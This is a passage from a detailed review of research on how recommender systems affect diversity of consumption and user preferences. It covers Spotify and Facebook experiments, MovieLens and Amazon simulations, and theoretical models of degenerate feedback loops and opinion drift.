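An experiment on Spotify had the opposite result for both kinds of diversity. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*) studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home screen showed each subscriber a shelf of ten podcasts. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. The treatment group saw ten that a neural network chose for each person, based mainly on their music listening.

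Personalization increased the number of podcast streams per user by 29% and also increased aggregate diversity. Across the 1,000 most streamed podcasts in each group, streams were spread more evenly with personalized recommendations (Gini coefficient 0.642) than with recommendations of popular podcasts (0.692). The mix of categories also differed more between listeners.

Individual diversity fell. Holtz and colleagues measured it by Shannon entropy, which depends on the share *s* of a person's streams in each category:

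entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 for someone who sticks to one category and 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between two. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. Personalization had also drawn in extra listeners, who might differ from the rest, so the researchers separately estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast whichever shelf they saw. For this group, personalization lowered entropy by an estimated 11.3%.

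Only 4.8% of the control group streamed any podcast, and those who did averaged about 1.6 streams. When a podcast belonged to several categories, Spotify's researchers divided each stream equally among them. One stream of a podcast tagged as both comedy and education therefore has an entropy of 0.69, the same as streaming one podcast of each kind. With so few streams per person, some of the fall in entropy may have occurred only because the neural network recommended podcasts with fewer tags. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the difference this explains. The result also depends on who is counted. Average entropy across everyone in the experiment rose by 21%, because people who streamed nothing scored 0 and personalization reduced their number.

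Some of the narrowing spread beyond the shelf. Entropy was 17.7% lower for podcasts that people started from the home screen and 3.3% lower for those they found elsewhere in the app, such as through search. But the effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared, so two weeks of personalized suggestions apparently didn't change what people looked for afterwards. The comparison is less useful from late May, when Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf, but the effects were already shrinking by then.

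This experiment had no feedback loop, because Spotify chose all the recommendations from data collected beforehand and didn't update them. The shelf also disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast. The results show how one round of personalization changes consumption, and a feedback loop would have to build on that change.

Observational data from Spotify also suggest that algorithmic listening is narrower. As Holtz and colleagues report, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that people's listening was more diverse when they chose the music themselves than when an algorithm did, and that people whose listening became more diverse did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. This doesn't show which caused which, since someone in the mood for variety may search for it. Anderson and colleagues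 also found that listeners with diverse habits were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety helps keep subscribers, the company has a commercial reason to limit any narrowing.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In the shop that Lee and Hosanagar studied, recommendations lowered aggregate diversity and left individual diversity about the same or slightly higher. On Spotify, Holtz and colleagues found that personalization raised aggregate diversity and lowered individual diversity. They suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity could all have contributed to the different results. Measurement can't be the whole explanation, because they also calculated the Gini coefficient across podcasts, much as Lee and Hosanagar did across products, and it moved in the opposite direction.

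The control groups probably explain more of the difference. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations in the shop with no recommendations, while Holtz and colleagues compared personalized recommendations on Spotify with a list of hits. If people left to themselves spread their choices widely, personalized recommendations concentrate those choices somewhat, and a list of hits concentrates them most, then personalization would lower aggregate diversity in the first study and raise it in the second.

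The same reasoning may apply to individual diversity. A list of the ten most popular podcasts is likely to include comedy, news and true crime, while a list for one person's taste may contain six comedies. Someone who picks two podcasts from the popular list is therefore more likely to choose from two categories. The shop had no list to compare with, and many people came for one product, so almost any suggestion could add variety. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experiment could test it on a single platform by showing one group no recommendations, a second group popular items and a third group personalized recommendations.

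A third experiment, on online news, had the same result for individual diversity as the Spotify experiment. Personalization reduced the variety of what individuals read, even in parts of the website that were not personalized (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019, cited by Holtz and colleagues).

### Repeated rounds with film ratings

These experiments were all short, so researchers use simulations to study what happens after many rounds of retraining. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. In each round they trained a recommender, gave every user a list, and simulated which film the user would pick, with films higher on the list more likely to be chosen. They added the pick, with an estimated rating, to the user's history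 before the next round.

Over 20 rounds, the average popularity of the recommended films rose for all three algorithms tested, including one that recommended the most popular films a user had not seen. Aggregate diversity also fell, meaning that the recommendations covered less and less of the catalogue. The change was strongest for a matrix factorization method that initially recommended a wide range of films.

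A short calculation explains the rise. Suppose the data contain *N* interactions with an average popularity of *P*, and the recommended films are more popular than that by *θ*. If users add *K* recommended films, the new average is

P + Kθ / (N + K)

The average therefore rises as long as the recommender favours popular films, which makes θ positive. If each of the 6,040 users adds one film to the million ratings, the average rises by about 0.6% of θ in one round. If those films have 500 more ratings than average, the increase is about three ratings. The formula doesn't predict whether the process speeds up, because that depends on how θ responds to the new data. If θ stays the same, each round raises the average slightly less than the one before, because the same number of new ratings is added to a larger total.

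Mansoury and colleagues also compared the genres in men's and women's histories. Women made up 28% of the users and gave a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the two groups' histories became much more alike, mainly because women's histories moved towards the original average, which men dominated. The researchers point out that this is a change in what the system records about people, not in what they like. It also differs from individual narrowing, since a history can move towards the average and still cover as many genres.

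Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated narrowing for individual users in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*. They described each film by 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" or "humorous", and measured the diversity of a set of films by the average distance between them, using a similarity measure from a MovieLens study by Nguyen and colleagues (2014). Average diversity fell by about 7% over the first ten rounds, from 6.75 to 6.30. By the 40th round, one user who had started with a broad mix was getting mostly science fiction and war films. When users tried to escape by changing their own ratings, the diversity of their recommendations did not change significantly.

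The simulated users, however, watched everything the system recommended and gave each film exactly the rating it had predicted. In the run that produced these results, each user watched 100 films per round, but users had rated only 94 films on average before the simulation began. After one round, the system's predictions therefore outnumbered the original ratings, and no user ever disliked a recommendation. Noordeh and colleagues found that recommending fewer films per round slowed the narrowing. Their simulation is a reasonable model of a recommender that receives no corrective feedback, but real viewers skip films and complain about them.

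### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues re-examined the "diversity paradox" that Fleder and Hosanagar had found in simulated shoppers, in which individual diversity rises while aggregate diversity falls. They gave their simulated users more independence and let the adoption rate vary. Four months earlier, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had also reported, from Amazon purchases, that the loop broadened what individuals bought, especially medium and heavy buyers, while it concentrated demand overall.

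The new study based its simulation on two real datasets. One contained the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people in the United States, covering 1,448 kinds of product. The other contained the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists.

1. Train and test a recommender on the first six months of real data.
2. On each simulated day, have each user make as many choices as the real person made on that day.
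3. Take each choice from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability equal to the adoption rate. Otherwise, use a model of what the person would choose independently.
4. At the end of each month, retrain the recommender on the new choices and update the model of independent choice.
5. Repeat for 24 months.

The researchers did this with eight algorithms and with adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times.

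At the end of the two years, individual diversity was generally higher when adoption was higher. The pattern was clear for Last.fm, where each user's Gini coefficient fell sharply as adoption rose, with every algorithm. It was weak for Amazon, where some algorithms produced the lowest individual diversity at intermediate adoption rates. Aggregate diversity on Amazon fell as adoption rose. With SpectralCF, an algorithm that uses patterns in the network of users and items, the Gini coefficient across products rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The best-selling product, coffee, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, the Gini coefficient across artists changed little, and with most algorithms it was highest at intermediate adoption rates.

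So far this looks like the diversity paradox, at least for Amazon. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation month by month, individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true:

| Average Gini coefficient of one user's choices | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Adoption rate 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

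Users who follow more recommendations start off with more varied habits because of it, and variety then falls at about the same rate in both groups. A comparison at month 24 alone would show that these users have more varied habits, but not that both groups' habits have become less varied since month 1.

In the example, users with high adoption have a coefficient 0.10 lower in both months, which is a real effect of following recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the increase in individual diversity "illusory", though it would be a mistake to conclude that these users' habits become more varied over time.

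Diversity on this measure can also rise without users discovering new items. On Last.fm, SpectralCF brought the top artists almost no new listeners, and the audiences of most other artists stayed nearly the same. Users mostly divided their time more evenly among artists they already knew.

### How much the simulated users decide

The central finding depends on why individual diversity falls over time, and the recommender may have little to do with it. In the simulation, diversity fell at a similar speed however often people followed the recommender. If the recommender were responsible, diversity should have fallen faster when people followed it more often, so the result points to a cause that all the runs had in common.

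One possible explanation is that Barlacchi and colleagues calculate each user's Gini coefficient from everything that person has consumed, so it can rise even if the person's habits never change. For example, a listener might play a favourite artist four times each month and two new artists once each. After one month the counts are 4, 1 and 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. After two months they are 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 0.47. After 24 months the coefficient is 0.65, so the listener appears much less diverse despite having discovered 48 new artists at a steady rate. The coefficient rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 0.67, much like the simulated curve for Last.fm.

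The other candidate is the model of independent choice. When simulated users ignore the recommender, they choose from a set of candidates in which 40% are items popular with everyone, 40% are items they have often consumed before, and 20% are new to them. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ sets how much the user explores and

V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

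Here *s* is the item's popularity, *G* is the user's own Gini coefficient, and *λ* sets the size of a small bonus for rare items. The term *c*, the user's average number of interactions, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice.

This formula has no term for how much the user likes a particular item. A jazz fan's taste for jazz matters only because jazz records appear among the candidates that the fan has often played before. Popularity has a direct effect, because the second term multiplies an item's chances by (1 + s) raised to the power G/τ. Popular items therefore attract more choices and become more popular still, as in the urn model. The exponent G/τ grows with G, so a user whose habits become more concentrated is drawn more strongly to popular items, which can concentrate those habits further.

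A simulated user who never looks at a recommendation is therefore already in a kind of feedback loop. Real people may be in one too, since they hear about hits from friends and return to favourites. But because the simulation includes this loop, an adoption rate of zero doesn't show what would happen without feedback, and the fall in individual diversity at higher rates can't simply be attributed to the recommender.

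The evidence on aggregate diversity is stronger. In the Amazon simulations, sales became concentrated faster at first when adoption was higher, so the recommender clearly contributed, though it is less clear that retraining did. Three algorithms, including SpectralCF, concentrated sales much more than the others. In the initial test, before any simulated feedback, these three had recommended between 2% and 7% of the products, while the other five had recommended between 39% and 71%. SpectralCF had recommended 1.7%, or about 25 of the 1,448 products. If users bought only those 25 products, in equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would be 0.98 even without retraining.

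A simulation could separate these effects by freezing the recommender after its first training and comparing the result with monthly retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues report no such run. Chaney and colleagues compared a single training with repeated retraining in their simulation, and found that users' excess similarity kept growing only with retraining. But they measured how alike users became, which again differs from both aggregate diversity and the diversity of one person's choices.

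Changing how users choose from a list seems to matter less for concentration. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) had each simulated user pick one of 30 recommendations completely at random. Some algorithms still became less diverse and more biased towards popular items, so the effect doesn't require people to favour the top of the list. They also found that reordering recommendations to include less popular items could keep working over repeated rounds, with suitable settings. The choice of algorithm also matters a great deal. In an earlier comparison of 12 algorithms, which the paper cites, methods of similar accuracy led to very different patterns of popularity.

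Simulations give conflicting results about whether recommendations narrow what each user consumes. Holzleitner and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others in which relying more on recommendations reduced the diversity of consumption, while in Barlacchi's Last.fm simulations it increased diversity. Measuring each month's choices separately, instead of the whole history, would help show which results come from a real change in behaviour.

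### The shapes of the curves

Where researchers followed a quantity over time, it usually changed steadily or levelled off:

| What the researchers followed | Shape |
|---|---|
| Inequality between songs in Music Lab, as visitors arrived | Fairly level |
| Effects of personalized podcasts on Spotify, after the experiment | Rapid fade |
| Popularity of recommended films, over 20 simulated rounds | Continued rise |
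| Gini coefficient of one user's choices, Amazon, over 24 simulated months | Almost a straight line upwards |
| The same for Last.fm | Fast rise, then levelling off |
| Gini coefficient across all items, Amazon and Last.fm | Rise that slows down |
| Similarity between users, Amazon | Rise that slows down |
| Similarity between users, Last.fm | Very slight fall, then level |

The retail experiment makes only one comparison between groups, so it provides no curve. Nothing in the table looks like a regime change. The slowing rise in concentration fits a feedback loop that becomes damped, but the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1, so it would have to level off eventually anyway.

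The steepest result comes from varying adoption instead of time. On Amazon, with the three algorithms that produced the most concentration, the similarity between users more than doubled as adoption went from 0 to 1, and it rose faster near 1. Five adoption rates are too few to distinguish an accelerating rise from a jump. A jump at 0.9, for example, would appear on a graph as a steep line between the points at 0.8 and 1.

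Averaging can also hide jumps. The monthly curves combine eight algorithms, each run five times. If concentration jumped in different months in different runs, the average would climb gradually through the year. Barlacchi and colleagues say that the algorithms behaved similarly over time, which makes a hidden jump less likely.

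## Models in which a user's interests run away

In most of the simulations described so far, people's tastes stayed fixed, and only their choices and the system's data changed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, 2019) models what can happen if seeing an item also changes how much a person likes it. The model gives each user a number for every item, which can be a single video or a whole category, such as chess. The number is high if the user is interested in the item and negative if they dislike it. At each step the system shows some items, the user clicks or doesn't click, and their interest in those items rises or falls.

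To measure how far a user has moved, take the change in interest in each item since the start, square the changes, add them up and take the square root. Someone whose interest in chess has risen by 3 and whose interest in cookery has fallen by 4 has moved a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if this distance has no limit, and they distinguish two versions:

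- **Weak degeneracy:** the distance eventually exceeds any value you could name, but it may come back down in between.
- **Strong degeneracy:** the distance eventually exceeds any value you could name and then stays above it.

Both definitions describe what happens given unlimited time. Neither says anything about speed.

### The linear rule

Suppose the system shows the same item again and again, so that its choice of items plays no part. In the simplest version of the model, each showing changes the user's interest by the rule

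next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

Here *b* is a push that is the same at every showing, and *k* sets how far an existing interest strengthens or weakens itself. Interest stays where it is if it equals −b/k. With b = 0.1, this resting point is 1 when k = −0.1 and −1 when k = +0.1. A user who starts with an interest of 2 then has the following interest after repeated showings:

| Showings | k = −0.1 | k = +0.1 |
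|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.99 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 351 |

Each showing closes a tenth of the gap between the user's interest and the resting point when k is −0.1, and widens it by a tenth when k is +0.1, so in the second case interest grows exponentially. The loop gain is 1 + k, because one showing turns an extra unit of interest into 0.9 units in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

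Interest settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0, though if k is below −1 it overshoots that value at each showing on the way. If k is below −2, each overshoot is larger than the last. If k is exactly 0, interest changes by b at every showing, but Jiang and colleagues give this case a probability of zero in the real world.

When k is positive, the direction in which interest runs away depends on where it starts. A user who starts at −1.5 instead of 2 moves down from −1 and dislikes the item more and more. Crossing k = 0 is a regime change, because interest settles if k is just below 0 and runs away if k is just above it. But the runaway is smooth and can be slow. At k = 0.01, the gap between the user's interest and −1 takes about 70 showings to double.

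### What the two theorems require

People don't react the same way every time, so Jiang and colleagues also let each change in interest be partly random. They prove one theorem for each of the two kinds of degeneracy, and both theorems apply to an item that the system never stops showing.

Weak degeneracy requires only that there is some level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible, plus a technical condition on how these probabilities vary. These conditions are loose enough to cover users whom most people would call stable. One example is the user with k = −0.1, with random noise from a bell curve added. This user's interest keeps returning towards 1, but large enough random changes can take it past any level. If it usually stays within about 1 of its resting point, it will be more than 5 away on roughly one step in 1.7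 million. This user is weakly degenerate, so weak degeneracy alone is no reason for alarm.

The theorem on strong degeneracy adds two conditions. The first is that a single step can't exceed some maximum size. The second is that the average step must be upwards by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and downwards by at least some fixed amount once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with certainty. The second condition matters more, because it means the outward push doesn't fade as interest becomes more extreme.

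Such a user's interests degenerate even when items are shown at random, only more slowly. Jiang and colleagues therefore hold that the user's own dynamics determine whether interests degenerate. The recommender can speed up or slow down the process, but can prevent it only by limiting how many times it shows each such item.

### Five recommenders in a simulation

To compare speeds, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items. The system showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in each item started at a random value between −1 and 1. The probability of a click was 1/(1 + e^(−interest)), which is 50% for an interest of 0 and 88% for an interest of 2. Each item had a step size, *δ*, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicking an item added its *δ* to the user's interest in it, and seeing it without clicking subtracted *δ*.

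They tested five algorithms, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest:

1. *Optimal Oracle* shows the five items with the highest δ.
2. *Oracle* has exact information about the user's current interests and shows the five highest.
3. *Thompson sampling* learns from clicks. For each item it draws a click rate at random from the range that the data makes plausible, and it shows the items with the highest draws.
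4. *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, also learns from clicks. It shows unseen items first and then favours those whose click rates could be high, given how uncertain the estimates are.
5. *Random* picks any five items.

With every algorithm except Random, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. The narrowing was faster with more accurate information, because the two learning algorithms had to use some of their recommendations to find out what the user liked.

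About half of the items have a negative δ. Under the printed rule, a click on one of these items lowers the user's interest in it, as when a listener quickly tires of a song, and a pass raises it, so the interest returns to around zero and hovers there. Jiang and colleagues say that, by their theorem, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but these items don't meet the theorem's condition because the average push on interest is towards zero. The simulated user therefore has some interests that run away and others that return to around zero. A recommender that keeps showing whatever the user currently likes most will end up showing runaway items, because interest in the others never gets high.

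### Why degenerate does not mean abrupt

Jiang and colleagues show that the distance from the starting point eventually grows in a straight line for all five algorithms. Once a user clicks almost every time, each showing adds δ and no more. The table follows an item with δ = 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, ignoring random variation:

| Times shown | Interest | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|
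| 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 250 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 500 | 5.1 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 99.996% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Almost exactly 100% |

An item that stays in the top five under Oracle appears 5,000 times. Under Random, it appears about 250 times, so the user's interest in it reaches only 2.7.

From the 500th showing to the 5,000th, interest rises tenfold but the probability of a click rises by less than one percentage point. A platform that tracks only clicks would see a smooth rise that levels off within the first tenth of the simulation. Most of the growth in distance after that has no visible effect on how this user responds to the item. This is gradual drift, even though it meets the strict definition of degeneracy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and that studying degeneration in practice would need a good way to measure them. They also show that the definition can apply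 to a scale with fixed ends, where degenerating means getting ever closer to one end.

### Noise and new items

Exploration damped the feedback in the urn model, but here it can have the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to Oracle's information and ran it for 20,000 steps. A little noise made interests degenerate faster. Without noise, Oracle mostly stays with the items the user liked best at the start, and some of these have a small δ. Noise occasionally brings up an item with a larger δ. The user's interest in that item then grows, and Oracle keeps recommending it. Above a certain level, more noise slowed degeneration because it spread exposure over more items.

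The researchers also varied the number of items from 10 to 10,000. A larger pool sped up degeneration under the two oracles, which could find faster-growing interests in it, but slowed it under the other three algorithms, which had more items to try. With 10,000 items, degeneration under UCB had barely begun after 5,000 steps.

A growing pool of items can stop degeneration. Jiang and colleagues started with 100 items, increased the total to either 600 or about 50,000 over 10,000 steps, and measured the largest change in interest in any one item. Even at the slower growth rate, degeneration stopped with Random and almost stopped with UCB. Stopping it with Thompson sampling required the faster rate. With the two oracles, growth slowed degeneration but never stopped it, because nothing makes them recommend new items when older ones score higher.

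A system that fills five places at every step from a fixed pool must keep showing at least one item indefinitely. If new items arrive as fast as the system fills places, it can limit how often each one appears. A constant flow of uploads may not be enough for a video platform to meet this condition. If a person's interest attaches to a category, a thousand new videos about the same conspiracy theory count as a thousand more showings of one item, and new categories appear much more slowly than new videos.

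### Opinions that average what people read

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a person reading news about a single issue. The person's opinion lies between −1 and 1, and each article takes one side, −1 or +1. After each article,

next opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article

where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The reader is more likely to click on articles that agree with them. With an opinion of 0.3, they click on 65% of the articles on their own side and 35% of those on the other. The recommender usually shows the side with the better click rate so far, but with a small probability, 5% in most of the simulations, it shows the other side.

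Suppose the weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, and the initial opinion is 0.3. If the recommender settles on the reader's own side, the average article is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the opinion settles on average at

(0.15 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.9) / 0.30 = 0.60

If early clicks happen to favour the other side, the opinion ends up around −0.30, compared with 0.15 when articles are chosen at random. The opinion doesn't run away, but personalization has either doubled its strength or reversed it, and luck at the start can decide which.

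This is the linear rule again, with 1 + k = β = 0.70. Since k is −0.3, the opinion has to settle. The constant pull towards the initial opinion helps, but even if α were zero, the opinion would settle at 0.9 or −0.9, the average of the articles shown. Someone who averages what they read can't become more extreme than the reading. In Jiang's simulation, by contrast, a click adds the same amount to an interest of 40 as to an interest of 4, and the item doesn't limit how much someone can come to like it.

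Making recommendations more random makes opinions less extreme but reduces clicks. If the recommender shows the other side 20% of the time instead of 5%, this reader's opinion settles at 0.45 instead of 0.60, and the click rate falls from 77% to 63.5%. A platform that tunes its recommender for clicks would choose the setting that moves opinions further, even if nobody there intended to change anyone's mind.

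Later models keep the averaging but change other assumptions. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) leaves out the initial opinion, so preferences move part of the way towards each recommendation. Preferences remain within the range of what the system shows, but algorithms that explore less can polarize them. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates many users with likes, watch time and viral posts. Populations that began neutral were more likely to become polarized, while those that began polarized did not become more so. Viral posts reduced polarization, presumably because they gave people on both sides the same things to watch.

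### Users who stay ahead of the system's estimate

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, criticize two features of Jiang's model. Its theorems assume that the system keeps showing every item forever, and in the model, a user liking one item gives no information about whether they like similar ones. The paper uses matrix factorization instead, so each response changes the predictions for all items with similar features.

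In this model, users are more likely to like an item than the system predicts when the prediction is favourable, and less likely when it is unfavourable. A predicted score of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance of a like, but for a moderately sensitive user the real chance is 79%. The system then raises its estimate, but the user's real preference is defined relative to that estimate, so it rises too and the estimate never catches up.

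Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system and the user can be in balance at only one point, where the user is equally likely to like or dislike everything. From any other starting point, the user's preferences, as the system records them, move away from that balance and become stronger at every step. The proof needs only mild assumptions about the variety of items. But the conclusion follows closely from how the model defines the user, whose preferences are always slightly stronger than the system's estimate, so the estimate keeps moving.

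The absence of a stable point is also a poor guide to how far preferences move in practice. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people with firm opinions hardly change them, so updates shrink as the score rises. In a simplified version with only one item, the expected update adds 0.17 to a score of 0.5, about 0.005 to a score of 2 and 0.00002 to a score of 3. The score never stops rising, but it would take more than ten million updates to go from 3 to 4. With many items, weaker interests can still grow, so the process lasts longer. In simulations with 100,000 items and 200 rounds, the user's chance of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on items that matched the user's initial preferences.

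The simulations also included catalogues in which problematic content made up only 1% of items, or as little as 0.1%. Even then, the system showed more and more of it to users who were already inclined towards it. The content reached them through ordinary items with similar features. Making the updates to a user's profile smaller over time slowed the process.

Two of the same researchers later worked on *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), which reached a different result by modelling users differently. In this model, people move towards whatever they choose, but an inherent preference keeps pulling them back. Under certain conditions, their profiles then reach a stationary point.

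### Users who notice and click less

Unlike the models so far, the one in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) has users who notice that their opinion is drifting and respond by clicking less. A click pulls the opinion towards the recommendation, as in the model by Rossi and colleagues. Without a click, the opinion moves back towards its initial value.

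In the paper's main example, a user starts firmly against an issue, at −1, and the platform recommends only content in favour, at +1. A user who always clicks ends up at about 0.38, mildly in favour. One who clicks less and less, and finally stops, returns to −1. A third kind of user checks their opinion after every eight recommendations and, if it has moved by 0.1 or more, clicks on three fewer of the next eight. With the paper's numbers, this user ends up clicking on two out of every eight and finishes each round of eight within about 0.01 of their original opinion. But the two clicks come at the start of each round and briefly swing the opinion to about +0.32. The simulated users change their minds very quickly in both directions, so they can easily undo the drift.

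Their follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), makes clicking random and adds the influence of friends. Whenever the user's opinion strays past a limit, the probability of clicking falls by a fixed factor and never rises again. If constant clicking would take the user past that limit, the probability is certain to fall to zero. The user in effect gives up on recommendations, though friends who still click pass on some of the recommendations' influence.

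Both papers start from a model in which opinions would have settled anyway, so clicking less only reduces a drift that was already limited. The same habit could do more in Jiang's simulation, where a user's interest falls each time they skip a runaway item. Someone who skipped a few videos whenever an interest became too strong could keep it within bounds.

### How well the evidence supports each kind of user

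The assumption that people remain attached to their initial views has the longest record. It comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how groups form opinions, which Davidson and Ye describe as backed by extensive empirical studies. Rossi and colleagues cite in-person and online experiments in which opinions moved closer together after discussion, as they would if people averaged their views. But these studies examine how people influence one another. A feed may work differently because it can always supply a more extreme video, whereas a person in a discussion hears a limited number of views.

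Jiang and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues' study of MovieLens as evidence that interest reinforces itself. The study found that the films recommended to users, and the films they watched, became less varied over time. Users' tastes may have narrowed, or the system may have offered less variety, so the finding can't establish the outward push that the theorem requires.

Kalimeris and colleagues report an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos seen in a week probably contained borderline nudity. For three weeks, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left another 37,000 as a control group. The first group gradually saw less of this content than the second, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The researchers see this as evidence that the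 loop had created a bad experience. The rise fits less well with the idea that users had come to want more of the content, because they should then have interacted less when the system showed them less of it. The result could be explained at least as well if their interest had stayed the same and the system had overestimated it.

As evidence that users respond to drift, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people say they adjust their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them. They also cite hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a usual level of feeling after a change. Someone who avoids clicking on a silly video to keep similar ones out of their feed is acting strategically, but this doesn't show that they would notice a slow change in their own opinions.

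People may also decline what the system offers. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, note that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan or false content, while records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes. In their simulation, users find most niche content unrewarding and rarely choose it when they have alternatives. The recommender learns from these choices to show less of it, which it can't do with an automated account that clicks on everything.

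None of these models bases the strength of its reinforcement or pull-back on measurements of real users. The most useful measurement would be how much another month of exposure changes the interest of people who already like something very much. If their interest rises by as much as it did the month before, they resemble the users in Jiang's theorem. If the increase shrinks towards zero, they are closer to the users modelled by Kalimeris and colleagues, and if their interest falls back, they are closer to those modelled by Rossi and colleagues.

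## Experiments on whether feeds change their users

Field experiments can measure some of what the models assume. Researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen people, leave other people's feeds alone, and survey both groups afterwards. Most of the large experiments are about politics. Several measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which puts results from different surveys on one scale. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 54% of it.

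### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, with more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform.

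People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found that this feed contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet after three months, the surveys showed no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

However, Meta was changing the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. For part of the study, the control group therefore had a feed with unusually strong measures against untrustworthy news. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about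 24% from 3 November.

The emergency changes could account for much of a prominent result from Guess and colleagues, who reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the changes had removed 24% of such content throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been 1 − 0.591/0.76, or about 22%. But they could have affected only the last 51 of the 91 days, so the gap would more likely have been around 32%. Both estimates are rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently.

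Guess and colleagues warn that a different alternative to the ranked feed might have produced different results. That caveat is about the treatment group's feed, whereas the objection is about the control group's. The attitude results therefore come partly from comparing a chronological feed with a cleaned-up ranked feed, so they are weaker evidence about the feed that Facebook users have in an ordinary year.

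Researchers also disagree about how much influence Meta had over its academic partners. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, deny that the research gave Meta control over how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings hard to replicate, and that failing to disclose this reliance hinders peer review. Munger's more basic objection, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, is that nobody can repeat the experiment. Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, so the platform Guess and colleagues studied had largely disappeared before they published.

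### How quickly YouTube forgets a viewer

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues measured how YouTube responds to its viewers by using automated accounts that imitate real people (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2024). They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans who had agreed to have their desktop browsing recorded. For the first experiment they chose 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. Such people accounted for only 1.1% of the histories in the larger sample.

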